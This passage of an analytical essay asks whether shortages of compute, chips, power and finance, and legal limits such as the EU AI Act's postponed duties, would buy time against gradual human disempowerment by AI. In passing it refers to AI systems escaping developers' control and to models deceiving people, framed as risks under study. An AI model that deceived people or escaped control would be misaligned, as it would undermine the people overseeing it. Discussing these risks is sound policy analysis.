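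Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the only limit on research, so the slowdown would be milder or absent if AI researchers could make up for missing experiments. The calculation also applies their result to the cost of using models, although they derived it for training.

### Can present trends last until 2030?

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* seems to contradict these forecasts. It examines compute, investment, data, hardware and energy, and finds no compelling reason why present trends must break before 2030. Training compute could keep growing four- to fivefold a year, which would give the largest models of 2030 about 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time of writing. The hardware for such a model would cost around $200 billion. Google DeepMind commissioned the report and gains if investors and governments believe it, but Epoch AI says the conclusions are its own.

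The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the report stops where its trend becomes hard to continue. It estimates that a leading training run uses about 2.5 per cent of the world's installed AI computing power, and that installed power grows 2.3-fold a year. If the compute of the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, its share nearly doubles each year, and the run would need every AI processor in the world after about five and a half years. If installed power instead grew threefold a year, as it did in 2025, this would take about nine years.

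The report also lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and a shortage of chips or energy as things that could break the trend sooner. It finds that continued growth is feasible, which is a weaker claim than predicting it. Both the report and the forecasts of slowing are consistent with rapid growth for another two or three years, followed by slower growth unless AI revenue rises fast enough to pay for ever larger purchases. I think growth in compute will more likely than not slow by 2030, though I am much less certain of the year than of the slowdown.

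### What railways and fibre left behind

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s suggests that a collapse in financing may not stop an expansion. In 1846 Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of railway. Share prices fell by roughly two-thirds between 1845 and 1850, and promoters never built about a third of the lines. But the projects approved between 1844 and 1846 produced some 6,200 miles of track, more than half the length of Britain's present network. Passengers made roughly 70 million journeys a year in 1850 and more than 300 million in 1870.

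Telecoms companies repeated the pattern around 2000, when they laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed. By common estimates, less than 5 per cent of American long-distance fibre was in use after the crash. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, listed assets of about $22 billion when it went bankrupt in January 2002. A Singaporean investor later bought 61.5 per cent of the company for $250 million. The wholesale price of carrying internet traffic in the United States fell by about 90 per cent between 2000 and 2005, partly because the equipment at the ends of the cables also improved.

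Bankruptcy removed the debt but left the track and cables in place, so the new owners could charge prices too low for the original builders to survive on. The same could happen with processors. If a buyer paid $20 billion for a bankrupt owner's processors that had cost $100 billion and had three years of use left, it would need about $8.3 billion a year to earn 12 per cent. The original owner needed $25 billion a year at 8 per cent.

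The comparison fails because track and fibre last for decades, while Alphabet assumes its servers last six years. Servers make up 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to Epoch AI, so most of the money goes into the part that ages fastest. If a crash stopped all purchases, and with the five-year life and past growth assumed earlier, 85 per cent of the world's compute would remain after three years, 61 per cent after four and none after five. The share would still be high after three years because most of the compute would have been nearly new when the crash came. In practice owners would run old chips for longer if nobody was making new ones.

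Buildings, substations and grid connections last much longer than processors, and they are among the slowest things to build. Companies returning after a long slump would have to buy new processors but could put them in existing sites, as telecoms companies attached better equipment to old cables. After a crash, the next boom might therefore have a smaller power shortage than the present one.

### What could turn a delay into a cap

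A permanent legal limit is the most direct way to cap the volume of AI work. It would have to apply in nearly every country with spare power, or data centres would move elsewhere, as the attractiveness principle predicts. It would also have to cover the replacement of old processors. A limit on training could instead prevent AI from learning new functions, while firms continued to hand over those it can already perform.

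Even a worldwide freeze on compute would not immediately stop the ceiling from rising. In the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress keeps slowing when experimental compute is constant, but it never stops. If β is 0.7 and the work per operation starts out tripling yearly, that work, and the ceiling with it, would rise about 9.5-fold in five years, compared with 243-fold if the tripling had continued.

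Forrester proposed reviving a declining city by clearing some of its old, cheap housing to make room for businesses, and deliberately keeping the resulting housing shortage so that an influx of newcomers would not undo the recovery. Governments could likewise choose the limit on AI that does the least harm and maintain it, instead of depending on whichever shortage comes next. Companies will try to remove every limit that money can remove, so a lasting limit probably has to be set by law.

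A war that closed Taiwan's chip factories would limit AI more abruptly than ordinary shortages would. A new leading factory takes four to five years to build, and in the meantime the processors in use would age without enough replacements. The amount of AI work might then fall, which would not happen in an ordinary shortage. If other countries could rebuild the industry, the war would cause a very long delay rather than a cap. It would impose a cap only if it also destroyed or closed off the supply of lithography machines, which every new factory would need.

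Investors returned to railways and telecoms after heavy losses, so a crash alone is unlikely to keep them away from AI for good. Even if AI work never became profitable, governments might fund it for military or scientific reasons. Lack of money would cap AI only if the United States and China gave up at about the same time, and each has a reason to continue as long as the other does.

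## What a delay is worth for human influence

If shortages of power, chips and money hold back delegation to AI for some years without stopping it, the value of the delay depends on what people do in that time. Kulveit and colleagues do not expect much from delay alone. They think rules limiting AI's influence would serve "mostly as stopgaps", because such rules mean giving up something valuable, and firms will try harder to get round them the more valuable it is. But they add that stopgaps may be important steps towards something more lasting.

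### What people could do with the time

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers used the time for safety research. He recalls that when others proposed a pause in 2023, nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. In his view, that year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but today's models are well worth studying. He also says the public needs time to deliberate on how to use AI.

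Most of his argument concerns AI systems that escape control, and the research he wants would make each system do what its developers intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would not be enough, since perfectly obedient systems could still take over people's jobs and offices. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, so for this problem the question from 2023 has only a partial answer. Besides better statistics, they suggest finding the thresholds at which the loss of influence becomes critical, making democratic procedures faster and more representative, and developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. Statisticians and legislators could start on some of this without a complete plan, so a delay has some value, though less than if people knew what to build.

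*We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post, argues more broadly that rapid change will strain social institutions that are already fragile. It also raises the concern that competition and the need to pay off debts drive the two leading companies. A developer with large debts has good reason to sell AI quickly to every firm and ministry, so expensive finance could slow the building of data centres while speeding up the handover of work to AI in existing ones.

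### How long a delay must last

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares politicians to Treebeard, a creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Whether a delay helps depends on how slow they are. Suppose that delegation would pass the point at which people lose their hold on institutions in year F, that a shortage postpones this by L years, and that a response strong enough to prevent it takes effect in year R. The delay changes the outcome only if

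F < R < F + L

If R is earlier than F, the response would have come in time even without the shortage. If R is later than F + L, it comes too late even with the shortage.

Legislators may also relax when they have more time. If the response slips by a share p of each year gained, the delay has to be longer than

(R − F)/(1 − p)

If a law would come two years too late, delaying the handover to AI by more than two years lets it arrive in time, provided the law itself doesn't slip. If the law slips by half the time gained, the delay must be more than four years. If it slips by all the time gained (p = 1), no delay is long enough.

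A delay in AI development also tends to cause a shorter delay in the rest of the economy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, even if it applied to every improvement from January 2027. Delaying one model's main training run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue.

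Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges, and he thinks the last one is slightly too low. He also wants a much longer slowdown, so low estimates suit his case. But the mechanism is plausible and applies to shortages too. A data centre that opens a year late delays delegation by a year only if its customers can't get the same work done elsewhere.

### Europe's postponed duties

A delay can be compared with the time the European Union took to make its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, and the EU published it in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). In between, legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT.

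The Act's strictest duties for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

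The duties will therefore arrive more than six years after the proposal. Few physical projects take that long. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives four to five years for Hyperion, a data centre of more than 1.5 GW that Meta expects to finish in late 2029 or 2030.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said that the EU was not backing down and only wanted standards and guidelines to be ready before the duties applied (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). That is a reasonable ground for waiting, since firms can hardly follow rules that haven't been spelled out. Raposo (2026), however, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that Brussels made cosmetic changes and bought itself time without repairing the law (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

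Before the final vote, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reported a different complaint from critics who want stricter rules. The Act's duties do not apply retroactively. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warned that a hiring system on sale before December 2027 might stay outside the law indefinitely unless its maker substantially changed it. Companies therefore have a reason to sell their riskiest systems early. If she is right, the effects of the postponement will last longer than sixteen months, because some of what firms delegate in that time may never come under the rules.

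If the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will grow about 3.6-fold in those sixteen months. In the growth model's worked example, delegated work would triple every year without a ceiling, but the ceiling only doubles each year. Delegation then takes more than four years to fall sixteen months behind where it would have been without the ceiling, and by that point it has grown 28-fold. Early in a shortage, delays to a law can easily exceed the time gained from the shortage.

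Even this comparison overstates the value of scarcity. The high-risk duties mostly concern decisions about individual people, such as who gets a job or a loan, and AI can make these for cents. A shortage of compute hardly delays handing them to AI, so L is close to zero for these functions.

The European case is limited evidence. A shortage of compute did not cause the postponement, so the case doesn't help estimate p, the share of a delay that legislators waste. The Act's rules for general-purpose models and most of its transparency duties also kept their dates. The same amendment banned AI systems designed to produce realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the package. So European legislators can act fairly quickly against a narrow harm that almost everyone condemns. But a gradual loss of influence has no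 obvious victim on any given day, and some voters would welcome many of the steps that lead to it.

### Capacity that piles up

A delay could also do harm if the means to hand work to AI build up during it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more compute for training. The equivalent for delegation is a supply ceiling far above the amount of work firms have handed over.

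The World Wide Web, a precedent for sudden growth, went quickly from an obscure technical standard to a household name. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Newman, 2026) attributes this to ingredients that were already in place. A reader of the AI Impacts blog suggested that AI might be more prone to overhangs than other technologies because most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, which a pause would stop, while AI may depend mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains a new leading model.

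The worked example shows how accumulated capacity affects the time available for a response. The last row of the table covers the earlier case of a five-year ban on use, during which companies keep building.

| Course of delegation | Year it reaches 10 | Year it reaches 1,000 | Years of growth in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 2.1 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Ceiling that doubles yearly | 3.0 | 9.4 | 6.4 |
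| The same ceiling, with a freeze from year 3 to year 8 | 3.0 | 12.3 | 4.3, after the freeze |

Officials who need time to draft laws and train inspectors gain almost three years from the freeze. But once the freeze ends, delegation grows nearly as fast as it would have without a ceiling. If officials can learn only by watching AI at work, they learn little during the freeze and then have about two years less to learn than they would have had without it. Amodei's remark about bacteria suggests that safety researchers learn the same way. A ceiling that rises slowly is better for this kind of learning because it spreads the growth over a longer period.

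*Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes two claims that people often confuse: that a pause does more harm than good, and that it does less good than it seems to. The table supports only the second, weaker claim, since the freeze still delays reaching the level of 1,000. To defend the first, opponents of a pause would have to show that the faster growth afterwards does more harm than the added years do good.

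*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, rejects the overhang argument altogether. It holds that making AI safe takes serial effort, meaning steps that people must complete one after another, and that building AI sooner doesn't provide that effort. It adds that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. His actions are a good reason to doubt his sincerity, but they don't refute the argument, because a large stock of hardware would make growth after a pause faster whoever built it.

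Physical shortages create less of an overhang than bans do. A chip shortage leaves no stock of chips to release when it ends. Processors waiting for a grid connection do pile up, but they lose value in the meantime. A financial crash creates a larger overhang, since half-empty data centres can take on work as soon as customers want it. So the overhang argument counts mainly against legal limits on use.

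Governments may evade legal limits on AI while they are still in force. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a forum discussion, one participant compares AI limits to the naval treaties between the world wars. The United States improved its ships within the weight limits, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its vessels, and Japan eventually left the treaties. If governments evaded an AI treaty in the same ways, less unused capacity would build up, but the treaty would also delay AI less.

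### What people conclude from a slow stretch

A shortage may also make governments less willing to respond, because legislators tend to act after visible harm, and a shortage that reduces the harm puts less pressure on them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that growth and apparent prosperity could hide a shift in economic power away from people, and a lull could hide it too. If expensive memory held the amount of work done by AI almost level for two years, a finance minister could tell parliament that the predictions of mass replacement were wrong and cut the money for retraining.

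Recent events only partly support this worry. In Texas and New York, the strain on the grid made AI more visible, but the bans that followed concern land, water and electricity. Winning cheaper power does not give voters any say over whether a machine decides their benefit claims.

People may also lose skills before AI replaces them, because firms and individuals stop investing in abilities they expect AI to take over. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". A student deciding whether to train as a court interpreter will weigh the cost of the course against a forty-year career. If she expects AI to do the work by 2032, a shortage that moves the date to 2034 will hardly change her mind. Working interpreters would keep practising for two more years, so a delay protects existing skills better than it produces new ones.

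### Restraints that nobody aims

One advantage of physical limits over laws is that they would still slow the growth of AI work if citizens had lost most of their influence. A law that protects human influence needs people with enough influence to pass it, enforce it and defend it against lobbyists. The gradual disempowerment argument is that delegation weakens voters and workers, which would weaken such laws too. A new memory factory takes two years or more to build regardless of how much power voters have.

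However, nobody designed these limits to keep people in charge. A shortage of compute makes AI more expensive both for a hospital that wants help reading scans and for a security service that wants to read everyone's messages, but the security service may have the larger budget. Scarcity can therefore favour those who already have money. It would also raise the price of tools that strengthen people's influence, including the AI delegates that Kulveit and colleagues propose.

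Any delay in AI also delays its benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a two-year delay would mean many preventable deaths. He still favours slowing down, but he rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He also runs a company that would lose its main business if AI development stopped.

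### How much time is enough

People who want a delay mostly disagree about how long it should be. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which is longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree on a slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car, not slow down. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lifland estimates that such a period, if kept up throughout, would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

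All three mainly address losing control of very capable systems. For their conclusions to apply to gradual disempowerment, they would need to name a response and show that institutions could complete it in the time gained. How quickly institutions would respond is disputed. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay from March 2026, suggests that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. If the disempowerment argument is right, the reverse should happen. One could test this by checking whether the industries that have handed the most work to AI get new rules sooner or later than the rest.

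Those who think delay is useless or harmful would need to show that institutions waste the time, or that growth afterwards is fast enough to cancel the gain. Europe's standards for high-risk AI should be ready by December 2027, and whether they are will be some evidence of how well institutions use a delay. If the Commission asks for another postponement, the duties on high-risk AI will slip into 2028, when forecasters expect new memory factories to start easing the chip shortage.
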